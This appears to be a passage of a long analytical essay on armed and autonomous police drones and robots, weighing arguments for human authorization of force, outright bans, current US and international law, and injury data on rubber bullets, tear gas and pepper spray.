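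In four of the five conditions, two autonomous robots, one on each floor, tried to interfere. Some followed the shooter at a distance of five metres, and others used software to predict where he would be in five seconds and raced there. Some robots were only present, some used a siren and flashing lights, and some also released smoke. Each condition had 30 participants, and the group without robots came from an earlier study.

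| Condition | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Robot moves in front of the shooter | 32.1 |
| Robot moves in front, with siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Robot follows at a distance, with siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |
| Robot moves in front, with siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |

The last condition had 46.6% fewer victims than the group without robots, a difference that remained significant after McClurg corrected for testing many hypotheses. For all the robots together, the reduction was 25.5%, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.057, against a threshold of 0.05). Smoke seems to have mattered most, since adding it to the siren and lights cut the number of victims by 35.6%.

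The simulated conditions favored the robots. Their sensors made no errors, and cameras always provided the shooter's location, so the robots never had to identify him. The experiment also didn't measure whether smoke would slow down people trying to escape. The participants were role-playing, although McClurg cites earlier work in which role-players resembled real shooters in shots fired, accuracy and number of victims.

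The result is somewhat encouraging for supporters of armed machines, but the robots were unarmed. If a robot can nearly halve the number of victims with noise, light and smoke, a school might reasonably start with those and leave out the pepper gel.

### From one gunman to a crowd

A school shooting is an unusually strong case for armed machines. One person is killing others and everyone else needs protection from that person. The alternatives to pepper gel are shooting the attacker or more deaths, so even a clumsy intervention might be worth the risk.

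At most protests, police without a drone could use gas from the ground, wait, or let the march continue, so the alternative isn't gunfire. In Tirana and Haryana, police used tear gas from the ground as well as from drones, so the drones seem to have added to the force rather than replaced it. The claim that armed machines save lives by replacing guns therefore applies only where police would otherwise have shot someone.

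The argument from patience applies to crowds more often, but it does little to justify the weapon. Police have little reason to use force against protesters who are only throwing bottles at a robot. They may have a reason if protesters are throwing bottles at people, but then someone or something has to pick out the throwers. Sinclair's human partner can stop the robot from making a mistake, but bottles can also hit a partner standing beside the robot, and the robot could then use force to defend the partner. His article also concentrates on seizures and arrests, where police have a particular suspect, and all the *Graham* questions are about that suspect.

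Enemark, who is open to armed police drones in other emergencies, doubts that police could justify them at assemblies. Tear gas can make a crowd panic or stampede, and weapons overhead might anger people who can't see the officers using them. In 2021, he believed that no police force had used an armed drone violently, although Israeli police had already done so in Gaza.

The case does apply if a gunman opens fire on a march. As in a school shooting, police then have an identifiable attacker and an urgent need to protect everyone else. A remote pilot might save lives by using a drone to spray the attacker with pepper gel, provided this didn't cause a crush among the people around him.

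## The case for human authorization of each use of force

Supporters of human authorization want a person to decide each time a police machine is about to hurt someone, even if the weapon is only pepper spray. A pilot who watches a gunman at a march and then decides to spray him has made such a decision.

Much of their argument comes from Heyns, the former UN rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. He set it out in a 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly and extended it in later articles on war and policing. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

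1. Police have a duty to protect everyone they face, including people they may have to use force on.
2. They may therefore use force only against a present threat from particular people, and only as much as that threat requires.
3. To judge this, someone has to understand what those people intend and what is happening around them at that moment.
4. Because force affects a person's life, body and dignity, that someone must be a human being.

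### What police owe a crowd

In the 2014 report, Heyns argued that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider the circumstances of each case, including what the person in front of them intends. A man who runs at a police line with one arm raised may be holding a rock, or he may want help for a friend who has collapsed. An officer can shout to him, see how he reacts, and help the friend.

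An armed drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", Heyns said in a statement carried in the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* (2014). He meant helping people and using as little force as possible, and he said police must limit force even when they use non-lethal weapons.

Police must have a reason to use force on the particular person, which Brehm calls a duty to individuate force. This duty also applies to arrests. Police need grounds for arresting a particular suspect, even if that suspect is pulling away rather than attacking anyone.

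Nothing so far requires a human to make this judgment, because a machine that understood people well enough could make it too. Heyns doubted that machines could grasp human intentions and the subtleties of behaviour, but advances in technology may make that doubt outdated.

### Why the decision should be a human one

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Heyns asks separately whether machines can target people properly and whether they should. He was writing about war. He expected the technology to improve, so he needed reasons that would still hold if the machines became very accurate.

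Heyns takes one of his arguments from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds to it, so they can't pass that authority to a machine. Heyns also compares autonomous weapons to mandatory death sentences. Human rights bodies object to laws that impose death on everyone convicted of a given crime, because the legislature has then decided the fate of people it knows nothing about. The programmers of an autonomous weapon likewise decide from hypothetical cases, and the person it eventually hits may not resemble any of those cases.

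Another argument rests on dignity, by which Heyns means that each person counts as an individual and isn't an object to be cleared away. Someone facing a soldier can hope, perhaps only faintly, that the soldier will relent, but a machine rules this out.

The case for human authorization may also apply to less-lethal weapons such as pepper spray. In the 2014 report, Heyns wrote about bodily integrity as well as life. He gave the example of striking mine workers, and said that a government that sent unmanned systems against them, even less-lethal ones, could easily seem to be treating them as less than human. In 2016 he concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement, and that the reasons against them were even stronger there than in war.

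Still, the argument weakens as the force gets milder. Nobody wants a human to authorize every closing of a car-park barrier, although barriers sometimes hit people. Heyns's remarks on self-driving cars suggest that authorization might be required only for devices designed to hurt people. These include pepper spray but not cars, which may injure someone but are designed to avoid it.

Asaro turned to police robots in *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016), named after a chant at American protests against police shootings. He used the term "deadly design problem" for the question of how to design a robot's interactions with people when it may use violence, or whether to rule violence out. An engineer could probably train software to recognize raised hands, but the legal guidelines on force are much harder to implement. An officer has to judge, for example, whether a threat is imminent and whether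 another warning would work, and a protester who ignores an order may be defiant or deaf. Asaro went well beyond asking for a human to approve each use of force. He called on robotics researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force on people, and to consider laws against them.

### The freedom to hold back

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue in *Programmed to Obey* that even a machine that followed the law perfectly would lack a soldier's discretion to hold fire. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never oblige them to. An autonomous weapon would attack whenever its rules allowed it, and would tend to use all the force the law permits against every legitimate target.

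Shany and Shereshevsky borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Walzer. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but no longer felt like it. They are more interested in the fact that Orwell had a choice than in the value of compassion, the usual point of such stories, because soldiers can also be angry and cruel. As long as a human decides, neither side can be sure how the encounter will end, and Shany and Shereshevsky think this openness is part of human dignity.

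They concede that if autonomous weapons did dramatically better than humans and greatly reduced suffering, that might outweigh the loss of choice. They also concede that engineers might one day build weapons that sometimes hold back as people do, which would weaken the argument.

The argument applies only partly to policing. Orwell's mercy saved a man the law did not protect, but the law on police use of force already protects people who threaten nobody. An officer who declines to hit a harmless protester is obeying the law, so there is less room for mercy beyond what the law requires. Police also have a duty to protect others, and an officer who watches a beating and chooses to do nothing may be failing in that duty.

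Police can choose not to use their lawful powers, and crowds depend on that discretion. A commander who could lawfully clear a road may let the marchers stay for another half hour because they are tired and will soon go home. Software that dispersed crowds whenever the law allowed it would make policing much harsher, even if it followed every rule.

### How much control is meaningful

A person can authorize force without meaningfully controlling it, for example by pressing "approve" on a picture too blurred to make out. The stricter standard of meaningful human control is meant to rule that out. Article 36, a British campaign group, first proposed it as a requirement for each individual attack. The standard became governments' main common ground when they first met to discuss autonomous weapons, in Geneva in May 2014, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international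 agenda*.

The term "meaningful human control" may have appealed to so many governments because it was vague. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes made it more precise in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the system and the surroundings; a human who can act and intervene in time; and someone who is accountable. For a tear-gas drone, that would mean a pilot who knows how the gas will drift in the current wind, can see who is standing underneath, can still cancel the drop, and will have to answer for it.

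Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini (2020) argue that a human should catch the machine's mistakes, be able to take responsibility, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives and dignity. They don't think one level of control suits every weapon, so they use a scale of five levels, which the table applies to a police drone.

| Level | Who does what | Does a human authorize the force? |
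|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator studies the scene, chooses a person and releases the spray | Yes |
| 2 | Software lists possible targets and the operator chooses among them | Yes |
| 3 | Software chooses one target and the operator must approve it | Yes, though perhaps only formally |
| 4 | Software chooses and will spray unless the operator objects in time | No |
| 5 | Software chooses and sprays | No |

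Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the first two levels by default and allow the others only as agreed exceptions. Several other writers are less strict. Shany and Shereshevsky accept a human who supervises the weapon and can intervene while it engages a target. Heyns even thinks programming the weapon and keeping the power to override it could be enough, if events move slowly enough for someone to use that power. He asks for human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, but not necessarily before every shot.

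Heyns's standard for war doesn't require human authorization of each use of force. A supervisor with a working veto might satisfy it, but a missed chance to object doesn't count as a decision under the definition of human authorization. The case for the stricter rule in crowd control therefore has to rest on how policing differs from war.

### Why a crowd needs a fresh decision each time

In war, one decision to attack a category of people can cover many shots, but police have no such category. Masked people in black may include firebombers, but wearing black isn't a reason to gas anyone. In *General Comment 37*, the UN Human Rights Committee asks police who have to disperse an assembly to direct force, as far as possible, at a specific individual or group engaged in or threatening violence. This lets police treat several people as a group, but only on the basis of what those people are doing,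 which they can stop doing.

The person who authorizes a release of gas has to judge the assembly as a whole. Under the Committee's comment, police may disperse an assembly that is no longer peaceful, or one where there is clear evidence of imminent serious violence that they couldn't reasonably deal with by milder means such as targeted arrests. An operator watching through a drone's camera can't decide that alone, because someone has to know whether officers on the ground could still make the arrests.

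The warning required before gas is used also gives the crowd time to change, so a decision made before the warning can be out of date when the gas is released. Suppose a commander sees 300 people, many of them throwing stones, and announces that gas will follow in ten minutes. Ten minutes later, 200 have left, forty more are trying to leave but can't get past a police van, and a dozen medics have arrived to treat someone. If a timer releases the gas, no one has decided whether to use it on the people who are there now.

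Heyns's 2014 report describes a German company's automatic system, rather like that timer, that releases tear gas when people ignore a warning and go further into a restricted area. It gives people a warning and a chance to turn back, as the rules on area weapons require. But the first person over the line may be there only because the crowd behind is pushing, and a system that senses movement over a line can't distinguish that person from someone who chose to cross.

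How often a human must renew the authorization depends on the weapon. Every projectile shot needs its own authorization, since each may hit a different person. Every release of gas probably does too, because the first cloud changes who is there, which way they are moving and whether they are still violent. One approval for all six canisters on a drone would be too broad, even if releasing the first was lawful.

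Requiring human authorization means that the machine will sometimes act too late. A firebomb may land while an operator is still checking that they have the right person, and a machine that didn't wait might have prevented the burns. Officers on the ground keep their ordinary power to defend themselves and others, so the requirement doesn't leave people defenceless.

### What General Comment 37 leaves open

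In paragraph 95 of the comment, the Committee forbids police at assemblies to use any fully autonomous weapon system "where lethal force can be used against assembly participants without meaningful human intervention" after deployment. The ban has no exceptions, but it is unclear whether it covers a drone that decides by itself to drop gas.

The wording of paragraph 95 better fits a narrow reading, in which the ban does not cover less-lethal weapons. The Committee treats these weapons as a separate group elsewhere in the same comment, with their own rules. It could easily have named them in paragraph 95 if it had meant to include them, especially since its members had wanted the draft to cover less-lethal force in 2019. The paragraph can also be read more broadly, because it refers to systems with which lethal force *can* be used, and tear gas and plastic bullets can both kill. On that reading,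 the ban would cover almost any weapon strong enough to disperse a crowd.

Heyns anticipated this problem in a footnote to his 2014 report, where he regretted the use of the word "lethal" in the international debate because it left out the weapons police were likely to use. He later joined the Committee and served as its rapporteur for General Comment 37, which uses the same word in its rule on autonomous weapons.

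The word "intervention" leaves a second gap, because it could cover a supervisor who watches the machine and can stop it. The paragraph therefore doesn't clearly require a human to approve each use of force in advance, even for a machine with a gun.

Paragraph 95 doesn't cover autonomous gas drones, but the comment's rules on gas still apply, so the drones aren't automatically lawful. However, those rules set conditions that a manufacturer could try to show its drone met, an argument that a flat ban would rule out.

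Other UN texts fill the gap only partly:

- In a 2016 report on managing assemblies, Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. They didn't limit this to lethal weapons. They also wanted police to use remote-controlled force only with the greatest caution.
- The Human Rights Committee's general comment on the right to life covers peacetime as well as war. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, the Committee opposed the development and use of autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment, unless someone has established that they comply with human rights law. It didn't say whether they could.
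- The 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons from UN Human Rights applies the usual tests of necessity and proportionality. It adds that officers should generally fire kinetic impact projectiles only at the legs or lower abdomen of a violent individual, to stop an imminent injury. Somebody therefore has to identify that individual, but the rule doesn't settle whether it must be a person.
- The 2024 model protocol on protests, which the special rapporteur Clément Voule prepared with other UN bodies, concentrates on how officers should plan, talk to protesters and calm things down, with force as the last resort.

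The clearest ban on autonomous less-lethal weapons is a recommendation by two experts, which binds no government. General Comment 37 has more legal weight because it is the Committee's interpretation of a treaty that most states have joined, but its ban covers only lethal force. A government could close this gap by adding one sentence to its own police law that bans autonomous weapons whether or not they are lethal.

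### The Geneva talks of November 2026

A weapons treaty could include such a ban. Amnesty International (2014) asked for a ban at the first Geneva meeting and wanted it to cover less-lethal robotic weapons, both in and out of armed conflict. Heyns urged the UN's disarmament and human rights bodies to work on the question together.

In November 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a week to decide whether to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they couldn't agree on a mandate. The talks broke down shortly before five in the morning on 21 November over Russian objections, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). More than 100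 states had been pushing for new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. But the convention works by consensus, and the conference settled for asking states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not create legal obligations.

Even if the talks had succeeded, they probably wouldn't have helped protesters. The convention covers armed conflict, and in 2001 its members amended it to state that it doesn't apply to riots and other internal disturbances. A treaty on autonomous weapons in war might make police drones politically harder to defend, but a government could comply with it and still use autonomous gas drones against protesters at home.

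### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Critics can make two objections to the dignity argument. The first is that it would also rule out force used by people. An officer who fires tear gas into a crowd hasn't considered most of the people in it as individuals either, so if that violates their dignity, police should give up tear gas altogether, whether a person or a machine releases it. The second is that human authorization may not help the people who are hit. A protester with a broken jaw gains nothing from learning that a tired operator approved the shot, and if the machine would have hit fewer people by mistake, the protester may have been injured because a human made the decision.

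The complaint about gas is partly right. Gas can't be confined to chosen individuals, so anyone who takes the argument for human authorization seriously should be uneasy about any use of it on a mixed crowd. But a person who releases gas can at least look at the crowd first and judge that nothing milder would stop the violence, and the people in the crowd can ask who made that judgment and why. Human Rights Watch warns that with an AI-based weapon, nobody may be able to reconstruct why force was used.

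The objection that human operators may make more mistakes is harder to answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1,000 situations where a shot would be unlawful, a human operator would shoot in 60 and an autonomous turret in 20. Requiring a human decision would then hurt 40 more people, and the dignity of those people matters too.

Heyns replies that human rights aren't only about numbers. States must not torture even to save lives, or watch everyone all the time even to make everyone safer. The comparison with torture doesn't quite work, because torture is wrong whoever does it, while the shot from the turret would have been lawful if a person had approved it. His comparison with courts is better, because most people would refuse to let a computer sentence them to prison, even if lawyers couldn't tell its judgments from a judge's. They want somebody to take responsibility for a decision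 that serious. It is less clear that they would feel the same about a burst of pepper spray, and they might well change their minds if the computer were far more accurate. Shany and Shereshevsky allow for that in their first concession.

Many decisions about using force on a crowd have no agreed right answer against which to count mistakes. Software may be more reliable than a person at factual questions, such as whether a man is holding a bottle. But deciding whether a march has blocked a hospital road for long enough to justify gas means judging how much disruption a city should put up with for the sake of protest. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, likewise argues that humans should decide where complex values conflict, though it accepts that autonomous weapons could potentially comply with the rules of war.

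Police can use the better software to reduce factual mistakes without letting it decide to shoot. The turret could require the operator's approval and also block any shot that its software classified as unlawful. If the operator and the software made mistakes independently, both would allow an unlawful shot in only about one of the 1,000 situations (1,000 × 0.06 × 0.02 = 1.2). The true number would be higher, because the same bad video would often mislead both, and operators might grow careless if they expected the software to catch their errors. The turret would also block some lawful shots, and people would occasionally get hurt as a result.

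## The case for keeping weapons off police machines

Prohibitionists would remove the turret no matter how many checks its operator and software perform. EFF, a digital-rights group, has argued since 2021 that police should not arm any robot or drone, even one that a person steers and fires, and even with a weapon as mild as pepper spray.

In June 2026 EFF said an effective ban would have to cover both drones and ground robots and rule out every kind of bodily harm, including from Tasers, rubber bullets, pepper spray and "kinetic strikes", such as ramming someone with the machine. Cities would also have to stop buying armed machines and keep police from hurting people with multi-purpose ones.

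### Why a human at the controls may not be enough

EFF thinks distance makes force too easy, while Enemark thinks it can make an officer more patient. An officer on the scene usually knows more about what is happening and has more chances to calm it down than one miles away with a laptop, who may also have less sympathy for the person on the screen. In 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*, EFF analyst Matthew Guariglia said that using force by pressing a button would be "so much less emotionally and physically burdensome" than drawing a nightstick or a gun.

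Operating a robot remotely may lead an officer who fears being shot to hold fire longer, but it may also lead one who is tired of a crowd to release gas sooner, because doing so takes no effort. EFF predicts that armed robots would probably increase excessive force but offers no measurements to support this.

EFF also expects armed machines to deter people from attending protests, even if police never fire the weapons. It expects hackers to try to take the machines over, as they have already done with police surveillance cameras. EFF also cites police use of a crowd weapon they already have. New York City paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to settle a lawsuit over officers' punitive use of an acoustic device on protesters, an abuse that human control did not prevent.

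The main argument for keeping weapons off police machines is "mission creep", the spread of equipment from emergencies to everyday policing. One example is the cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone mast to locate people's phones. American authorities adopted it from foreign battlefields in the name of fighting terrorism, but police later used one to find a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

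A rule that requires a human operator could also loosen over time. Guariglia compares it to the line-of-sight rule for drones. He says companies were already selling police drones that could fly for miles a few years ago, and they shrugged off questions about the rule. Better sensors later gave the regulator a good reason to grant waivers, and better target recognition might one day seem an equally good reason to stop requiring a person to fire the weapon. If the drones were already armed, this might take only a software update and a change to the manual.

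A legislature can repeal a ban too, but police would then still have to buy the weapons, train the pilots and explain both to a city council, which would give opponents more time to object.

### Dallas, 2016

Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman who had already killed five officers and wounded nine others, according to *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (Har and Lauer, 2022).

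The episode supports part of EFF's argument. In one night, Dallas police turned a bomb-disposal robot they already owned into a bomb. Only a ban on using robots to hurt people would have stopped them. A ban on buying armed machines would not have applied, because the robot was unarmed when they bought it.

But in 2022 the Florida branch of the American Civil Liberties Union still described the Dallas case as the only time a robot had delivered deadly force in the United States. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that police don't buy everything companies show them. He said companies had offered special mines for ending stand-offs and worked on body cameras with facial recognition, but departments did not want them.

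### San Francisco, 2022

San Francisco nearly gave its police written permission to kill with robots, as Dallas police had done. A new California law required police to list their military-grade equipment and seek public approval to use it. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a line to the draft policy that barred police from using robots to exert force on anyone. The police struck it out, according to AlterNet's *San Francisco Police Department wants to use robots to kill criminal suspects* (2022). They had 12 working robots and had never used any of them to attack someone. A spokesman quoted by The New Civil Rights Movement said that killing someone with a robot would be "a rare and exceptional circumstance".

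On 29 November the supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots carrying explosives when lives were at stake and no alternative was available. A coalition of 44 community groups opposed the policy in a letter that EFF published. A week later the supervisors temporarily banned deadly force by robot and sent the question back to a committee. Across the bay, Oakland had dropped a similar plan within a week that October, as EFF noted.

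The reversal suggests that public pressure can stop mission creep, at least before police have used the weapon. It also gives some support to people who prefer regulation to a ban, because a law requiring police to ask permission first gave opponents their chance. The ban that followed covered only deadly force and did not apply to a robot with pepper spray, which is why EFF no longer considers San Francisco's policy a sufficient model.

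Better evidence of growth comes from the city's unarmed drones. EFF reports roughly 350 flights in 2024 and more than 3,500 in the first five months of 2026, a rise from about 29 a month to more than 700. In *EFF to San Francisco Police*, Lipton and Hussain (2026) argue that the police have expanded their use of drones beyond what their written policy covers. Police who want a tool for emergencies may end up using it every day, although none of these flights involved a weapon.

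### New Orleans, 2026

In February 2024 the New Orleans police published a drone manual that prohibited weapons of any kind. A new version, the New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), appeared on their website in June 2026. It was dated 21 June and allowed weapons with the superintendent's written approval. The activist group Eye on Surveillance noticed the change and began calling city council members. The text disappeared on 30 June, and the version dated 1 July prohibits weapons and hazardous materials of any kind.

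The department told 404 Media that the earlier text was a draft for review and that it "will not be equipping drones with weapons". It did not explain how or why the draft was published. If its account is right, officers never had this permission. But someone did draft the clause, which would have replaced a flat ban with a rule allowing weapons if one official approved them.

The June text barred police from using drones to deploy "any specialized weapons" against people at an assembly, so it did not directly allow them to gas a march. But another item let officers deviate from the manual's procedures in an emergency, or with the approval of the captain overseeing the operation, who had to document it within 24 hours. A captain who read that item broadly might have set aside the protection for protesters.

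Kasakove (2026) reported that the July version also dropped the department accountability bureau's quarterly review of drone use. In August the city council voted unanimously to require quarterly reports on drone flights.

None of the three American cases shows armed machines spreading from emergencies to protests. The Israeli tear-gas drones come closer, since their use spread from the Gaza boundary fence to a mosque compound in Jerusalem.

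### What American law already forbids

Guariglia (2026) wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that many Americans are realizing that no laws protect them from armed police machines. This claim is too strong for drones. A few months earlier, he had told 404 Media that he didn't see how police could legally arm drones.

The main obstacle to arming police drones is section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which bans drones with dangerous weapons and carries a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation. The section takes its definition of a dangerous weapon from a criminal law on weapons in federal buildings. The definition covers anything that is used to cause death or serious bodily injury, or could readily do so, except a pocket knife with a blade shorter than two and a half inches.

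A gun clearly meets this definition, and a heavy gas canister that falls on people's heads probably does. Pepper spray is harder to classify. In *United States v. Neill* (1999), a federal appeals court applied a similar definition from the sentencing guidelines and treated a bank robber's pepper spray as a dangerous weapon. A court might see a police drone differently, and the makers of a very mild spray could argue that it doesn't cause serious injury.

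The section also doesn't apply to ground robots, and the FAA can authorize exceptions without a vote in Congress. The FAA doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, which may be why a company can offer schools pepper-spray drones while members of Congress are still proposing a way for police to get approval.

State laws vary a lot. North Dakota's 2015 law is the best-known example of a ban that was narrowed before it passed. The original bill would have prohibited all weapons on police drones, but a lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry had it changed to allow less-lethal ones, according to Privacy SOS's *New North Dakota law allows police to weaponize drones*. The resulting law forbids police to authorize drones with lethal weapons. It doesn't override the later federal rule, so police there would still need the FAA's permission for any device that counts as a dangerous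 weapon.

In 2023 Illinois barred police from putting any weapon on a drone, lethal or not, including projectiles and chemical irritants. Virginia forbids state and local agencies to deploy a "weaponized" drone, except in operations at Wallops Island, but its law doesn't list which weapons that covers. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* described a New York bill that exempts police and a Montana bill that would bind them too. In 2017 Connecticut legislators considered banning armed drones for everyone except the police.

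City council members have also proposed rules. In 2021 two members in New York introduced a bill to stop police from using armed robots, and Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for the rest of the world. According to Hoodline's *City Council Rushes To Keep NYPD Robo Cops Unarmed* (2026), a new bill in April 2026 would bar the city's police from arming robots or using them in ways likely to injure people, but it explicitly excludes drones. The bill would therefore not cover the machines that police abroad have used to gas crowds. In October an Atlanta council member, Liliana Bakhtiari, introduced the Human Authority over Lethal Technology Act, WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026) reported. Its title includes "lethal", a word whose use in the international debate Heyns regretted.

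The most detailed recent proposal is the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), which a House committee recommended in May. The bill would criminalize making, selling, owning or operating an armed robot or drone, with a minimum of 18 months in prison. Its definition of a weapon includes chemical irritants and kinetic impact projectiles. Police could use armed machines only to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They could also train for such property destruction. People harmed by a violation could sue, and police would have to report each use publicly.

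This bill would let a police robot blow open a door to reach a hostage, but not spray the hostage-taker. The bill comes close to what EFF wants but leaves two gaps. Police could still own some armed machines, which would then be available in an emergency like the one in Dallas. And a camera drone may not count as armed even if a pilot flies it into someone's face.

| Rule | Police drones | Police ground robots | Less-lethal weapons |
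|---|---|---|---|
| Section 363 (2018) | Yes, unless the FAA authorizes the weapon | No | Only those that can readily cause serious injury |
| North Dakota (2015) | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois (2023) | Yes | No | Yes |
| New York City bill (2026) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Massachusetts bill (2026) | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |

*"Yes" means that the rule restricts, or would restrict, that kind of machine or weapon.*

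### Makers' promises

Manufacturers have sometimes restricted weapons on robots where the law does not. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, forbids customers to arm its robots and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does. It also worked with the ACLU of Massachusetts on an earlier version of the state's bill. In 2022 it and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Ghost Robotics, which did not join the pledge, had already built a robot dog with a rifle and marketed it to the military.

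A company can also change its mind. In 2020 Skydio, a large American supplier of police drones, wrote that "we will not put weapons on our drones". In an interview on 15 June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had got some things wrong and had led people to believe it would stop the military from arming its drones. He now thought that people who risk their lives should decide how to use the drones.

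Bry was answering a question about military customers, and he did not say that Skydio would help police arm drones. EFF's conclusion that the company won't restrict what any customer does goes further than his words, but his reasoning about soldiers seems to apply to police officers too, since they also risk their lives. Skydio supplies drones to the New Orleans police, among many others.

### What a ban might cost

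Suppose a man with a gun is holding six people in a bank, and a small drone could get through a broken window and spray him before he reacts. Under a complete ban, police would have to send in officers, try to shoot him from outside, or wait, and somebody might die who would have lived if they had used the drone.

Connecticut senator John Kissel defended the police exemption in his state's 2017 drone bill as being for "very limited circumstances", according to TheBlaze's *Connecticut bill would allow police to put deadly weapons on drones* (2017).

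EFF accepts that an armed robot may look reasonable in rare cases, such as Dallas, but it still wants a ban because it thinks the wider danger to the public is greater. If emergencies like Dallas are very rare, few people would die because of a ban. Prohibitionists who make this argument must also acknowledge that if armed robots have hardly been used since Dallas, there is little sign of the spread that EFF fears.

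They can reply that the law and public opposition have prevented the spread. That is plausible for San Francisco and perhaps for New Orleans, but cases where nothing happened can't prove it.

A narrower law might keep most of the benefit. It could forbid weapons on police machines except against someone who is killing people, as the pending federal bills do, or it could ban armed machines only at assemblies. The Policing Project's *Police Robots* proposes a framework for regulating the machines instead of banning them. The drawback of an exception is that police who may use an armed drone against a gunman need to own one and train with it, so they will also have it available when a march gets rough.

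A ban on weapons would still leave police with most uses of robots. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) divides police uses of robots into first response, force, law enforcement and proactive policing. An unarmed drone could find a gunman in a bank, show officers where the hostages are and carry in a phone.

### Where the three positions divide

The three positions still differ on injury, crowd reaction, recognition, oversight and responsibility. Enemark and EFF disagree about how distance affects officers, but even a patient operator won't help much if gas from a drone makes people panic or fight back.

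EFF expects police and manufacturers to blame each other when an autonomous machine wrongly injures someone, and it fears that companies will cite trade secrets to block an investigation. Supporters of human authorization hope to prevent this by identifying the person who decided to use force.

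## How badly less-lethal weapons injure people in crowds

A less-lethal weapon can hit the wrong person, or the right person in the wrong place, and the harm depends heavily on the weapon. Sinclair would let an autonomous device use a Taser or pepper spray but not a gun, which relies on something like the assumption that mistakes with less-lethal weapons are minor. If the worst mistake were to sting someone's eyes for ten minutes, it might not matter much whether a person had approved the use of force.

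### Projectiles and gas

*Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (Haar, Iacopino and colleagues, 2017) reviews 26 studies of rubber bullets, beanbag rounds and similar projectiles. The studies covered 1,984 people, of whom 53 died and 300 had a permanent disability. Among the survivors, 71% of the injuries were severe, but "severe" here means only that the injury needed professional medical care, from stitches to surgery.

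The outcome depended mostly on where the projectile hit the body. Hits to the head and neck caused about half of the deaths and more than four-fifths of the permanent disabilities. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 ended in blindness. Only 7 of 738 limb injuries left a permanent disability, though one person died after a hit to the knee sent an air bubble to the lung.

INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights later did a similar search of studies from 2016 to 2021. Their *Chemical Irritants* (2023), a chapter of the same report, covers tear gas and pepper spray.

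| Review | Weapon | People in the studies | Deaths | People with a permanent disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haar and colleagues, studies from 1990 to 2017 | Projectiles | 1,984 | 53 | 300 |
| INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, studies from 2016 to 2021 | Projectiles | 2,190 | 12 | 945 |
| INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, studies from 2015 to early 2022 | Chemical irritants | 119,113 | 14 | 19 |

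Many of the projectile injuries came from ammunition that a police machine would be unlikely to carry. Metal birdshot, a hunting load that Indian police fire at crowds in Kashmir, hit 1,669 of the 2,190 people in the later review, and metal projectiles caused all 12 deaths. In the earlier review, bullets containing metal caused 237 of the 300 permanent disabilities. The turrets at Hebron and al-Aroub fire sponge-tipped rounds, whose soft nose is meant to spread the impact. Haar and colleagues found some evidence that newer designs like these cause fewer deep wounds, but warn that every projectile of this kind can fly unpredictably.

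Gas usually does much less harm. In the irritant studies, 56% of the injuries were temporary symptoms such as pain and streaming eyes, and another 37% were minor. About 4% were severe enough to need treatment such as surgery or a hospital stay.

Canisters seem deadlier than the gas inside them. The chapter attributes all 14 deaths, 11 in Iraq and three in Syria, to canisters that hit people in the head. This conflicts with its later mention of a death from respiratory arrest after someone fired gas into a home, but canisters caused most of the deaths either way. The chapter also counts 59 injuries from direct hits, 55 of them to the head. The ACLU's *Chemical Irritants*, a fact sheet on an earlier review, lists 231 canister injuries, which blinded at least six people in one eye and led to at least three amputations.

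Pepper spray has the best record. Semple, Jenkins and Bennell reviewed 22 documents in *Injuries and deaths proximate to oleoresin capsicum spray deployment* and found that the injuries it caused were consistently minor. Its use was also generally associated with lower odds of injury for both the officer and the person sprayed. There are exceptions, such as a person in the irritant studies who permanently lost vision after being sprayed directly in the eye. Still, Sinclair's argument is much stronger for pepper spray than for projectiles.

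### Why nobody knows the risk per shot

Of 1,984 people whose rubber bullet injuries were written up, 53 died, or about 3%. That percentage can't be used as the death rate for everyone hit by a rubber bullet, because the people whose injuries were written up differ a lot from that larger group.

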